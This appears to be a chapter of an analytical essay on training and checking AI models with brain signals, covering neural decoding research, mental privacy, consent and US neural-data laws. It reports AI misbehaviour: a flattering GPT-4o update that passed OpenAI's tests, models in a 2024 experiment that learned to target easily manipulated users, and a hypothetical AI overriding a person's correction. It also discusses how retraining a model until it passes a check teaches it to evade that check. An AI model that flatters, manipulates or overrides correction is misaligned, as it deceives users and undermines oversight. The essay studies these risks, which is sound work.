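The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that a flattering model can pass a company's tests. OpenAI later wrote that its offline evaluations generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the model in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The comparison test could not expose the problem because it measured approval, which the update had been partly trained on.

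A brain recording might well have matched the training reward, since users' valuation signals would probably also have been high if they enjoyed the flattery. A check is useful only if its result can differ from the training reward, as the testers' judgement did.

Training on approval can also produce worse behaviour than general flattery. In a 2024 experiment, Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. This behaviour would be hard to detect from an average satisfaction score. Brain signals could make this targeting easier, because a person who reacts unusually strongly to praise would stand out in the recordings even if her clicks looked ordinary.

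### Images and sentences chosen to drive the brain

Researchers have deliberately raised activity in chosen brain regions. They first train an encoding model, the reverse of a decoder, to predict brain activity from an image or a sentence. They then search for images or sentences with a high predicted response and show them to an animal or a person to test the prediction.

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used synthetic images to push activity in V4, a visual area of the primate brain, beyond its natural levels. Experiments on people have had more modest results. Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, used scans of eight people to train models to predict brain responses to images, then tested images selected with those models on six other people. Images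 with the highest predicted response in face, body and word regions produced more activity there than images with average predictions. The effect was larger where the model was more accurate. Synthetic images did no better than the best photographs in the main face and body regions, and did worse in the main word region.

An image designed to activate a brain region can also work in people whose data were not used to build the model. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, started with random noise and altered it over 2,500 steps to raise the predicted response in a target region. They made the images using models of four people's brain responses, then showed the images to four other people. In three of the five target regions, activity was significantly higher for images made for that region than for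 images made for the other regions.

The most relevant image experiment targeted the amygdala. In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) altered 65 photographs with a predicted response near zero to raise the prediction. Many turned into faces with strong expressions, open mouths and visible teeth. In six new people, these images produced more amygdala activity than the original photographs, but no more than the best of 72,000 natural photographs. Attempts to lower activity below that of the originals had no statistically significant effect. A company that wanted to raise amygdala activity could therefore do about as well by searching a photo library.

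Chen and colleagues also took precautions against the selection problem. They used one encoding model to alter the images and another to check them, and stopped once the checking model's prediction had reached 95% of its largest change. Images from later steps often converged on very similar content. But they also used the checking model to pick the best of five versions of each image, so the images were optimized for that model too, though much more weakly. They warn that the search may exploit prediction errors on unfamiliar images. The scans of new people were a stronger test than either model's predictions.

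Sentences are closer to what an AI assistant produces. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) recorded brain activity in five people as they read 1,000 six-word sentences. A model trained on these recordings predicted responses to new sentences with a correlation of only 0.38. The researchers then used the model to search about 1.8 million sentences for the 250 with the highest predicted response in the brain's language network. In three new people, these sentences produced 85.7% more activity than ordinary ones. In a second experiment, which presented similar sentences in groups to four other people, the increase was 12.9%.

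The sentences that raised activity most included "Turin loves me not, nor will." and "Jiffy Lube of -- of therapies, yes." They did so largely because they were surprising and not quite well formed. An AI trained to raise this signal might learn to write such sentences, and the writer would be no better off for the extra activity in her brain. Better decoding wouldn't solve this problem, because the activity was real.

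Tuckute and colleagues also altered sentences directly, instead of using only ones that people had written. Sentences altered to raise brain activity did so by 57%, but those altered to lower it failed. The altered sentences often resembled lists of words, which the model had not learned to handle. This looks like the kind of blind spot shown in the table above, although the researchers tested only two people.

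None of these experiments was designed to raise the valuation signal in the vmPFC or ventral striatum, so they do not show how easily an AI could do that. However, they show that a model with modest accuracy can find effective stimuli if it has enough candidates to choose from.

### Predicting the response without recording anyone

A developer who had to scan somebody for every reply could test only a limited number of replies. Encoding models, which predict brain responses, remove this limit, and they have improved quickly. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (March 2026) announced one that predicts fMRI responses to video, sound and text. Meta released the model and its code under a non-commercial licence and presents it as a tool for neuroscience, medicine and building better AI systems.

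d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, describe how it works. TRIBE v2 takes the internal representations that existing AI models produce for the video, soundtrack and words, and learns to map them to brain activity. The researchers used more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people to train and test it. For people it had not met in training, it predicted the group's average response better than most individuals' own scans did. On the clearest dataset, its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's response, twice that of the typical participant.

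The model predicts only the average across people, so it is not a better source of information about one person than a scanner is. Adjusting it with up to an hour of someone's recordings improved its predictions for that person. Its predictions were two to three times less accurate for deep brain regions than for the cortex, which is a drawback for studying the ventral striatum, a deep region. The model also treats the brain as a passive observer, so it does not represent a person making a choice.

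Other groups are building similar models. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or began building large models of human or mouse brains this year, and that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in the approach. Neuroscientists disagree about whether such models will help explain how the brain works. In *Scientists built an AI called "Concept2Brain" that simulates human brain waves*, Dolan (2026) describes an open-access tool that predicts EEG responses to pictures or text.

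Some developers already treat these predictions as a measure of engagement. The app *TRIBE2*, built on Meta's model, combines predicted activity in five brain zones into an engagement score and is meant to show where a video loses viewers.

There is little reason to trust such a score yet. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, ran Meta's model on the first minute of 48 YouTube videos and compared its predictions with the moments viewers replayed. After they corrected for position in the video, the correlation was 0.06, indistinguishable from zero and from the 0.04 they got from loudness alone. Predicted vmPFC activity did no better, and the version of the model they tested leaves out the ventral striatum. The results rule out a correlation above about 0.14 for the overall measure, but all the videos were already popular,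 and replays are an imperfect measure of interest.

Sahu and Pandey also trained a model to predict replays from the simulated brain activity. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the actual replays, but they got the same figure without the brain data, by assuming that each video's replays followed the average pattern of the others. Under a stricter correction, the model's predictions for a video matched the replays of other videos just as closely as its own. Without these checks, a company could easily have sold the model on the basis of the 0.47 correlation.

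A predicted brain response is two steps away from what a person wants. If the prediction has a correlation of 0.4 with the person's actual brain response, that response has a correlation of 0.5 with value, and the errors are unrelated, the prediction has a correlation of only 0.2 with value. The prediction is also much easier to optimise than a measured response, because a computer can score millions of replies overnight. Training would therefore optimise most heavily for the version of the signal that is least correlated with value.

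### Should an AI have access to a brain state at all?

In online debates about alignment, some people argue that an unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with its users' goals, should never have access to anyone's brain activity. Brain recordings would give it immediate feedback on which arguments frighten, please or persuade a person, including reactions she would have kept to herself. Even an AI with no hostile goal could learn to manipulate her if its reward depended on those reactions.

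More information can also weaken a safeguard. In some proposed designs, an AI accepts correction because it is unsure what the person wants. If it became confident that it could predict her wants from her brain activity, it might treat her objection as a mistake and carry on.

The objection is strongest against giving an AI live recordings while it is talking to someone. It is weaker against a one-off study in which researchers look at recordings after the conversation and the AI never receives them. An unaligned AI would be dangerous even without brain data, since it can learn a lot from what people type. That is a reason to be careful with text, and it doesn't justify giving the AI a better source of information about people.

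Supporters of neural signals can offer three safeguards: using the signals only as a check, keeping the raw data on the person's device, and asking the person to confirm any inferences drawn from them.

If a developer uses the decoder only as a check or veto and trains the AI on other evidence, the AI has no incentive to find the decoder's blind spots, so a disagreement between the decoder and the reward model remains informative. The developer can easily lose this advantage by repeatedly retraining the AI until it passes the check, which amounts to training it on the check. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, using another AI model to filter out harmful answers during training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The image generator that retries until the EEG suggests satisfaction also selects for the signal, though only weakly, because it produces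 at most six images.

A veto can also block mostly harmless replies. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 replies are harmful and that the decoder correctly classifies 80% of each kind. It would block 40 harmful replies and 190 harmless ones, so only 17% of the blocked replies would be harmful. If distress counts as a sign of harm, the veto would tend to block candid replies and let flattering ones through. The AI could become more flattering even though the developer never trained it on the signal. It would be safer to use the decoder to flag replies for review, and to consult it rarely when choosing between versions of the AI.

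Keeping the raw recordings on the writer's headset makes it harder for the company, or anyone who breaks into its servers, to extract other information from them. But the headset still has to send something for the AI to use. Even if it sends only "satisfied" or "not satisfied" after each reply, a developer can train the AI on those labels just as well as on the full recording. Local storage therefore doesn't stop the AI from learning to flatter the writer. Nor does it protect against models like TRIBE v2, which don't need a recording of the person they are used on.

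**Confirmation by the person.** The AI could treat the signal only as a reason to ask her a question, and act only on her answer. This corrects many decoding errors and lets her reject a reaction she doesn't endorse. A false alarm would waste a few seconds of her time, but she wouldn't lose a good reply. But with the numbers above, the AI would interrupt her after almost a quarter of its replies, so she might start agreeing just to get rid of the question.

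Confirmation can't fully protect her from flattery either, because she may approve the flattering reply for the same reason she clicked on it. If the developer then trains the AI on her confirmations, it is training on approval again, with the brain signal determining when the AI asks for it. The AI should wait until the effect of the praise has worn off before asking her to confirm. When it asks, it should show her the request for candour she made before she sent the draft.

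## What do mental privacy and consent require?

When an AI asks the writer whether a comment upset her, it has already detected a reaction she might have wanted to keep to herself. Her answer can change what the AI does next, but it can't undo the detection. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the recording can reveal and whether she has really agreed to it.

### How a recording differs from a rating

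When the writer rates a reply, she decides what to say, and she can be polite, exaggerate or leave the rating blank. She can also decide whether to switch on a headset, but she can't easily control what it records. Her click on one of two replies conveys at most one bit of information, while two seconds of EEG from 64 electrodes, measured 250 times a second, produce 32,000 numbers. Most of them have nothing to do with the reply, and she has no way to search them for things she would rather not share.

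*Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns* (Sankaran and Chiong, 2026) compares speech decoders to the Kodak, the first portable and affordable camera. The Kodak let strangers take a detailed picture of someone without asking, and it appeared two years before Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published "The Right to Privacy" in 1890. Sankaran and Chiong think people are already used to losing control of their data, and that the new danger is how much detail a speech decoder could record about a person's inner life.

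Ordinary use of an AI isn't perfectly private either. The writer's choice of words, or the time she sends her draft, may reveal that she is anxious. But she can reread a message before she sends it.

### Do people need a new right?

Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, argued that existing human rights may not be enough, and identified four new ones. *Neurorights* (2026) defines them as follows:

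- Cognitive liberty is control over one's own mental processes, including the choice to use or refuse neurotechnology.
- Mental privacy is protection against others obtaining, inferring or exploiting information about one's mental states and brain activity.
- Mental integrity is protection against harmful interference with the brain.
- Psychological continuity is protection of personal identity against technology that could disrupt it.

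According to *Neurorights vs. neuroprediction and lie detection*, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and colleagues propose a different list: free will, mental privacy, personal identity, fair access to mental augmentation, and protection from bias. Only mental privacy appears under the same name on both lists.

Nita Farahany, an ethicist at Duke University, bases her case on cognitive liberty. The essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* summarises her argument that people who know others can observe their thinking will censor their thoughts as well as their words. This self-censorship would also make brain signals worse evidence of what a person wants. If the writer knows that a headset is scoring her reaction to criticism, she may concentrate on staying calm instead of on the criticism.

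Farahany told Scientific American that she now worries more about what a device does with brain signals than about where the data goes afterwards. She and her colleagues want developers of brain-computer interfaces to have a legal duty to act in the user's best interests, as a lawyer does for a client. A developer with such a duty could not use the writer's pleasure in praise to keep her talking to the AI.

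Sceptics reply that human rights law already protects privacy and freedom of thought, and that courts and governments only need to apply these rights to new technology. According to *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (2025), an advisory committee of the UN Human Rights Council leans towards this approach. The two sides mostly agree on which interests deserve protection but disagree about how the law should protect them. Sceptics also point out that if a company infers that the writer is depressed, she has much the same complaint whether it used her brain activity or her typing.

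Ienca and Andorno defended their proposals using the legal scholar Philip Alston's criteria for new human rights, which *A Latin American perspective on neurodiplomacy* lists. Under these criteria, a new right should be valuable to society, consistent with existing human rights law, precise enough to create obligations, and likely to win international agreement. Mental privacy is clearly valuable, but it may not be precise enough because the term covers two different things.

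### Thoughts and profiles

Ienca (2026), in *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, distinguishes a narrow and a broad sense of mental privacy. The narrow sense concerns what a person is thinking, feeling or intending at a particular moment. The broad sense concerns statistical inferences about her traits and risks, such as depression. A company could make these inferences without decoding any of her thoughts.

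Ienca stresses that a decoder interprets brain activity and doesn't read thoughts directly. Decoding can still violate a person's privacy, just as reading their diary does, even though that also takes interpretation.

Decoding a person's thought without permission is objectionable largely regardless of what anyone does with it, while a profile of that person does harm mainly when somebody uses it to rank, charge or exclude people. A satisfaction decoder creates both risks, because it estimates the user's reaction to each reply, and months of these estimates amount to a profile.

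### What implants can read

Implants currently decode language best. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with ALS who has 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. When he tries to speak, the system turns the attempt into text. In tests with prompted sentences and a vocabulary of 125,000 words, it got more than 99% of the words right. He used it at home for over 3,800 hours, averaged 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. Accuracy was lower in everyday use, where he rated 53% of his sentences as completely correct, corrected another 13% and rated 26% as mostly correct.

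He had to try to speak, so the system was decoding something he meant to say. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such implants can also pick up words that people only imagine saying. For three people with severely impaired speech, the word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct sentence) was between 14% and 33% with a 50-word vocabulary. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, which two of them tried, it was between 26% and 54%.

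Those participants were imagining sentences on request. To study inner speech that nobody had asked for, Kunz and colleagues had two people count coloured shapes on a screen, without telling them how to count. The decoded numbers tended to rise during each trial, which suggests that the implant was picking up silent counting. When the researchers asked people to think about something such as a favourite film quote, the decoder produced mostly gibberish.

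A decoder trained only on attempted speech also responded to inner speech, so a user might reveal words she meant to keep to herself. Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. They trained a decoder to treat inner speech as silence, which worked on recorded data, but they had not yet tried it live. They also gave one participant a mental password, a phrase she had to imagine saying before the system would decode anything. The system was 98.75% accurate at detecting whether she had used it.

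That is impressive for a first test, but a device that runs all day would need to do better. If it mistook one silent sentence in 100 for the password, someone who silently formed 2,000 sentences a day would unlock it by accident about 20 times a day. The password also protects the user only from unwanted output. The implant has to keep recording to recognise the password, and anyone with access to the recordings could run a different decoder on them.

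### What scanners and headsets can read

In 2023, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin decoded language from brain activity without surgery. According to the US National Institutes of Health summary *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), three people each listened to 16 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner. Decoders trained on their scans could then often capture the gist of a new story, though rarely its exact words. For example, a decoder turned "I don't have my driver's license yet" into "she has not even started to learn to drive yet."

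The researchers reported two reassuring results. A decoder trained on one person failed on another, so it needed the cooperation of the person being decoded. People could also defeat it by silently naming animals while the story played. The first result is less reassuring now, because *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* (2026) notes that researchers have transferred such decoders between people by matching their brain responses to silent films. The new person still has to lie in a scanner, but not for 16 hours of stories. Naming animals would be little help to someone in the writer's position, because she can't do it while reading comments on her draft.

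fMRI has also produced descriptions of videos that people watched or deliberately recalled. In Horikawa's *Mind captioning* (2025), the method is described as an interpretation of mental content, not a literal reconstruction, and its use on daydreams and other spontaneous images is left for future work.

Newer systems use magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that neurons produce. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) reports that one such system got 29% of characters wrong on average, and 18% for the best participant. The participants were healthy, skilled typists who memorised short sentences and typed them inside a scanner. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported an error rate of 67% with EEG. The system often confused neighbouring keys, which suggests that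 it mainly detected finger movements, so it would probably reveal little about a sentence someone thought of but did not type.

Some other results depended less on brain activity than they seemed to. Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, examined an influential method for decoding the words people hear. Its accuracy on 50 common words was 22.3%. When they replaced the recordings with artificial signals that contained no brain activity, its accuracy was still 22.0%. The method cut the recording into overlapping pieces that each began at the start of a word. The overlaps revealed how long each word lasted, and the decoder had learned to guess words from their duration.

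Timing can't explain most of the typing result, because the EEG recordings contained the same kind of timing information but gave far worse results than MEG. After removing the shortcut, Jayalath and Parker Jones reached a word error rate of 65.6% from one brain response per word and 36.6% from five. These figures are for a 92-word vocabulary, and the system was given the start time of each word.

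EEG is closer to what an AI user might wear. Jain (2026), in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, recorded one person for about 49 hours with 19 gel-free electrodes while words from a story appeared one at a time. The decoder ranked candidate words, and the right word was among its top ten more often than chance. Its performance was still improving as the data grew. But Jain points out that a decoder can't be trained directly on spontaneous inner speech, because there is no record of what the person was silently saying.

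Consumer headsets mostly estimate general states such as alertness, tiredness and anxiety, according to Scientific American. So they threaten privacy mainly in Ienca's broad sense, while implants can also threaten it in the narrow sense. Consumer devices, which are the easiest to buy, have the weakest oversight. A review by the Neurorights Foundation, an advocacy group, found that 29 of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies had access to users' brain data with no meaningful limits, The Colorado Sun reported in 2025.

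### Consenting to decoders that don't exist yet

Consent should be informed, but a developer can't tell the writer everything that future decoders might extract from her recordings. Cathy Kipp, a Colorado state senator who sponsored a law on neural data, asked The Colorado Sun what companies might be able to read in five years from data they collect today. Her concern is reasonable, since Jayalath and Parker Jones got better results by changing the analysis, without a better scanner.

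There is a limit to what later decoders can find, because they can't recover information that the recording never captured. The developer can lower this limit by keeping less. If T is what is on the writer's mind, R is the recording and L is a label computed from the recording alone, then

I(T; L) ≤ I(T; R)

where I is the amount of information that one quantity provides about another. If the headset deletes the recording and keeps only "satisfied" or "not satisfied", the label holds at most one bit per reply. No future decoder can turn that bit back into her thoughts.

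A year of labels could still reveal a lot if the company also has her conversations. It could learn which subjects upset her, or whether she enjoys a kind of story she has never mentioned liking. The developer should tell her this and ask again before using old data for a new purpose. If it wants to keep raw recordings for research, it should say that it does not know what they may reveal and let her refuse without losing access to the AI.

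### Consenting to one use

A person who consents to a satisfaction reading has not consented to a health check, even if the same recording could be used for both. If the writer's readings fall for six weeks, whatever the AI says, she may have lost interest in the novel, or she may be depressed. The developer could notice this pattern without building a depression detector, so it has to limit what it does with the satisfaction labels as well as promise not to decode mood.

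Ienca recommends different safeguards for the two senses of mental privacy. For decoding particular mental states, he recommends consent tied to a stated purpose. For inferences about traits and risks, he would add a review of whether the inference is necessary and proportionate, and independent oversight to stop companies from using the data for other purposes. Consent alone is weak protection here because a person can hardly foresee every correlation that a company might find.

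Whether recording brain data is necessary depends on what it adds to people's own reports. In the crowdfunding study, people's ratings predicted their decisions as well without brain data as with it. If the same is true of a satisfaction decoder, a developer who could ask users has no good reason to record their brain signals. A signal that adds nothing fails the necessity requirement even if it is accurate and the person has agreed to the recording. A research study can be an exception, since its purpose may be to measure what the signal adds, but it needs only some volunteers, not every user.

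### Freedom to refuse

Paid raters may well be the first people asked to wear headsets for AI training, since adding EEG to their existing sessions should cost little. But a rater who needs the work may not feel free to refuse. A developer could make the choice freer by offering raters who decline the headset the same pay and amount of work, and by ensuring that supervisors never see an individual's readings.

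Voluntary schemes can also become compulsory in practice. Suppose an employer invites staff to share readings of how well they concentrate. The people with the best readings have the most to gain and agree first. The employer may then suspect that those who refuse have something to hide, so the next-best group agrees as well. Eventually refusing reveals almost as much as taking part. Preventing this may require barring employers from using the readings at all, even when workers offer them.

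A service that requires a headset puts less pressure on users if they can easily choose another AI. A discount for wearing one is harder to judge, because it may be a fair payment to a rich user and close to a demand for a poor one. Consent is least free when someone depends on the device. The man in the study by Card and colleagues used his implant to talk to his family and do his job. If he had to share recordings with a company to keep using it, he could refuse only by giving up his main way of speaking. In fact, the system has an optional privacy mode for when he does not want the researchers to record data.

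### Taking consent back

The writer can take off the headset, and the developer can delete her recordings, but a model trained on them may still reflect them. By then, the recordings may have been used to train a decoder, whose labels on replies were used to train a reward model, which was used to train the AI. A promise to "delete your data" means little unless the developer specifies which recordings, labels and models it will delete or retrain.

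If a user withdraws, the developer can easily delete a decoder that works only for her. For a shared decoder, the developer could divide users into 50 groups, train one model on each group and average the models' outputs, so that removing one user would mean retraining only one of the 50 models. Retraining a large language model because one of its thousands of raters has withdrawn would cost far more, and her influence on it is probably tiny. The honest course is to tell her before recording starts that the developer can't undo the language model's training on her data, and to set a date after which her data will enter that training.

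Publishing neural data is also hard to reverse. Kunz and colleagues have made the data behind their findings public, which is good scientific practice because it lets other researchers check the results. But once those researchers have copied the files, a participant who changes her mind can't make them delete every copy.

Even a perfect system for withdrawing consent wouldn't fully protect a user, because other people's recordings can help to decode hers. A decoder shared across people needs fewer recordings of each new person, and a model like TRIBE v2 can predict the average response to a reply with no recording of her. She can't withdraw consent on behalf of the hundreds of volunteers whose recordings were used to train such models, so her protection has to come from limits on what developers may do with the predictions.

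### When a brain signal is the only way to answer

Refusing to decode brain signals can also harm people who can't speak. Existing communication aids usually produce fewer than 15 words a minute, according to Sankaran and Chiong, compared with 150 to 200 in fluent speech. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, may be able to move only her eyes. If she loses that ability too, brain signals may be her only way to communicate.

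One participant in the study by Kunz and colleagues could move only his eyes and depended on a ventilator. His motor cortex was more active when he attempted to say a word than when he imagined saying it, although neither produced visible movement. This is encouraging because it suggests that people who are almost completely paralysed can still send a deliberate signal. However, the experiment with him used only seven words and did not test conversation.

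Some people can't use this method because a stroke or disease has damaged the speech-motor cortex. They may need a decoder that reads meaning from other parts of the brain, where activity also reflects private thoughts. Sankaran and Chiong therefore oppose a ban on such decoders. A ban would protect the privacy of people who have other ways to communicate but harm those who have none.

It is difficult to get consent from someone who cannot yet communicate. A person with ALS can decide in advance, while she can still speak. After a sudden stroke, a relative may have to agree to a trial on the patient's behalf. Once the system works, its operators should ask the patient whether she wants to continue.

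They would first have to show that the decoder works. They could ask her 20 yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether she has a sister. A decoder that guessed at random would get at least 15 right only about 2% of the time. They could then repeat important questions. If each answer is right with probability 0.8 and the errors are unrelated, the majority of five answers is right about 94% of the time. Repetition won't help if she has misunderstood the question or the decoder favours "yes", so they should also ask the question in opposite forms, such as "Do you want to stop?" and "Do you want to go on?"

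These arguments support giving people a voice, but not recording everyone else's reactions. Sankaran and Chiong note that the market for speech implants may be too small to repay the investment, which leads some critics to suspect that helping patients is a cover for surveillance. A company could address that suspicion by keeping patients' recordings out of its other products.

### Signals people send and signals they give off

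Sankaran and Chiong propose that the ethics of a speech decoder should depend partly on communicative intent, that is, whether the person is trying to tell somebody something. Activity in the speech-motor cortex is usually strong only when she tries to speak. Activity that represents meaning can be similar when she talks, watches a film or thinks privately, so a decoder that relies on it is more likely to reveal something she did not intend to share.

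*Superintelligence, Superintimate* suggests making this a rule, so that commercial devices could decode only from motor areas unless a patient gave informed consent to more. The rule would be easy to check, but where a signal is recorded is a poor guide to whether the person meant to share it. Kunz and colleagues decoded silent counting from the motor cortex. Synchron's implant, which also records there, picks up a signal that a user is about to make a mistake. Ienca adds that speech-motor recordings could reveal how a disease is progressing or whether a drug is working, even if the person never mentions either.

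Intent is a better guide than location, and researchers can partly measure it. Kunz and colleagues found a pattern of brain activity that distinguished attempted from imagined speech in all four participants. Intent can still be unclear. In a slip of the tongue, a person means to speak but not to say the word that comes out, so a system should let her correct what it decodes.

There is a good argument that a developer should refuse to count any signal a person did not mean to send. The writer can explain her request for candour or take it back, but her brain's response to praise is more like a blush, which she does not control. If a developer weighs that response against her request, she has in effect testified against herself without deciding to speak.

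But people respond to involuntary signs all the time, and often should. A good editor adjusts to an author's mood without withholding criticism. It would be strange to forbid an AI to do the same if the author had agreed to let it watch for such signs.

Whether a person meant to send a signal should therefore determine how much authority the AI gives it, not whether the AI may notice it. Consent to a recording makes it permissible to collect involuntary reactions, but it doesn't make those reactions statements of what the person wants.

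| Signal | Does she send it on purpose? | What an AI could reasonably do, with her consent |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted speech | Yes | Treat it as her answer, and let her correct it |
| Inner speech after a mental password | Yes, if she meant to unlock the system | Show her the text before acting on it |
| Response to a mistake | No | Pause, or offer to undo the last step |
| Satisfaction reading | No | Ask her about it, but not overrule what she says |
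| Signs of illness or low mood | No | Use them only for a purpose she has chosen |

The hardest case is a person who can't send any deliberate signal. Her carers may still detect signs of pain or distress, and they should act on them, as they would for an infant. They could turn down the noise or change her position without claiming to know what she would say. But they should not decide to end treatment on the basis of these signs, because distress does not show that she wants to die. For that decision, they should look to what she said when she could speak and to the people who know her.

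## What do neural-data laws allow an AI developer to do?

Suppose the company that runs the writer's AI also sells her a headset. The headset records her EEG while she reads the AI's replies, and a decoder labels each reply "satisfied" or "not satisfied". The company uses the labels from all its customers to train a reward model for the next version of the AI. Few laws forbid this outright, but most of those that apply require her consent. Some American states require less, and the European Union is stricter about headsets on employees than on customers.

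### What the American states cover

In the United States, most rules written for neural data are state laws. Colorado passed one in 2024, California, Montana and Connecticut had followed by mid-2025, and Vermont and Delaware did so in 2026. *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the first four. All four base their definitions on measurements of the nervous system, but some cover only the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord), while others also cover the peripheral nervous system (the nerves connecting the brain and spinal cord to the rest of the body).

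EEG from a headset measures brain activity, so it meets the basic definition of neural data in each state below. Whether the law protects it depends on the exceptions.

| State | In force | Nervous system covered | Main limit on protection | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Central and peripheral | Covers data used to identify people | Consent |
| California | January 2025 | Central and peripheral | Extra protection only if the company infers characteristics | No prior consent, but users can limit the use |
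| Montana | October 2025 | Central and peripheral | Binds only companies involved in genetic testing or genetic data | Express consent |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Central only | Exception for internal research | Consent, and a necessary purpose |
| Vermont | January 2028 | Central only | Exception for internal research | Consent, and a necessary purpose |

In Colorado, the company could argue that the law's rules on sensitive data don't apply to its headset. The state protects neural data as "biological data", a term that covers measurements used, or intended to be used, to identify someone. A satisfaction decoder doesn't identify anyone. Victory doubts that the definition covers many consumer uses of neural data, if any. The definition would apply if the headset used EEG to recognise which family member was wearing it. A lawyer for the writer could reply that the statute lists neural data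 as biological data without repeating the identification requirement, but the company would have a serious defence.

If Colorado's rules apply, the company needs consent before it processes the data. *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025* (Spivack and Victory, 2025) reports that the company must ask again to continue after a user has been inactive for 24 months. If the user withdraws consent, the company must delete the data, anonymise it or make it permanently inaccessible within a reasonable time.

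California lets the company start using the writer's EEG without asking her first. The state gives sensitive information extra protection only when a business uses it to infer characteristics about a person. A record that the writer liked a reply is probably such an inference, particularly if the company keeps it with her account. She could then tell the company to limit its use of her EEG to roughly what an average customer would expect from the service. Someone who buys a headset to personalise her AI would expect the company to use the readings to choose the AI's replies, but she might not expect it to use them to train a model for millions of other people.

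Montana has strict rules on neural data, but they probably don't apply to an AI company. They require separate express consent before neural data is shared with another company or with researchers, or used for marketing, and people can have their data destroyed. However, the state added neural data to a genetic privacy law that binds only organisations that sell genetic tests or handle genetic data. A company that sold only headsets would not be covered, though it would be if it also sold DNA tests. Victory suggests that legislators may have carried over this limit by accident.

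Connecticut and Vermont come closest to regulating the headset directly. Connecticut's act applies to businesses that control sensitive data, no matter how few people the data concerns. Vermont's applies to a company that handled the sensitive data of at least 3,000 residents, or the personal data of at least 35,000, in the previous year. A large AI company would probably meet the second threshold through its ordinary users, but a start-up with 2,900 headsets in Vermont might meet neither.

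Delaware's governor signed another law, HB 380, on 2 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require companies to get opt-in consent for neural data (Delaware News, *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses*, 2026). The processing must also be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purposes the company disclosed, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*. The law generally applies to companies that handle the personal data of at least 10,000 consumers.

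Delaware's rules on sales would matter if one company made the headset and another trained the AI. The headset maker could sell the labels only if the sale was strictly necessary for a product the writer had asked for. It would also need her consent and have to keep a record of it for five years. Vermont also requires consent for a sale, but doesn't require the sale to be strictly necessary.

Public officials enforce these rules, and users generally can't sue over violations. Until the end of June 2029, Vermont's attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. The state's legislature has said it may let consumers sue if it doesn't give the attorney general enough money to enforce the act.

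### Is training the reward model necessary?

The Vermont General Assembly's *S.71* (2025), which the governor signed in June 2026, requires both consent and that the processing be "reasonably necessary" for the purposes for which the company collected the data. Delaware has a similar two-part requirement. Accounts of Connecticut's rule differ. Spivack and Victory summarise it as requiring consent unless the processing is reasonably necessary, while the Neurorights Foundation's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* describes consent as required. A cautious developer would get consent and also limit processing to what is reasonably necessary.

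*From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, discusses a case similar to the headset one. A company collects neural data for an app that trains people to focus, then uses the data to train its own AI models for that app. Cooley finds a credible argument that this use is necessary because it improves the product the customer signed up for. But the act doesn't settle the question, and the answer may depend on how the attorney general and the courts interpret it. Licensing the data to another company's AI project would be much harder to justify.

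The reward model falls between these cases. It would improve the AI the writer uses, but it would also shape every other product built on the same language model. The company's argument would be stronger if it trained a small model only for her, since that is closer to what she bought.

A company might try to avoid this problem by stating a broad purpose at the start, such as "improving our AI systems". Training the reward model would then be necessary for that purpose almost by definition. Cooley advises companies considering this strategy to get experienced legal advice. If courts accepted the strategy, the second half of the test would require little beyond consent.

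Connecticut and Vermont both require a data protection assessment, in which a company weighs the benefits of using sensitive data against the risks to the people it describes. If the headset added as little to people's own ratings as brain scans did in the crowdfunding experiment, the company would have little benefit to list in the assessment, which the state's attorney general could demand to see. But neither act requires a decoder to outperform a thumbs-up button, so a plausible hope of improvement might be enough to satisfy the law.

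Both states' laws also contain an exception that could remove much of the consent requirement. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-113* (2025), a company's duties do not restrict its internal use of data to "conduct internal research to develop, improve, or repair products, services, or technology". Vermont's law uses the same words. Read literally, the exception could allow a company to train a reward model on neural data without consent.

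In Vermont, a company relying on this exception would have to show that the exception applied, that its use of the data was necessary and proportionate, and that it used no more data than it needed. A regulator could also argue that training a commercial model is production rather than research. Still, a developer who wanted to avoid asking for consent would probably try this exception first.

### What valid consent looks like

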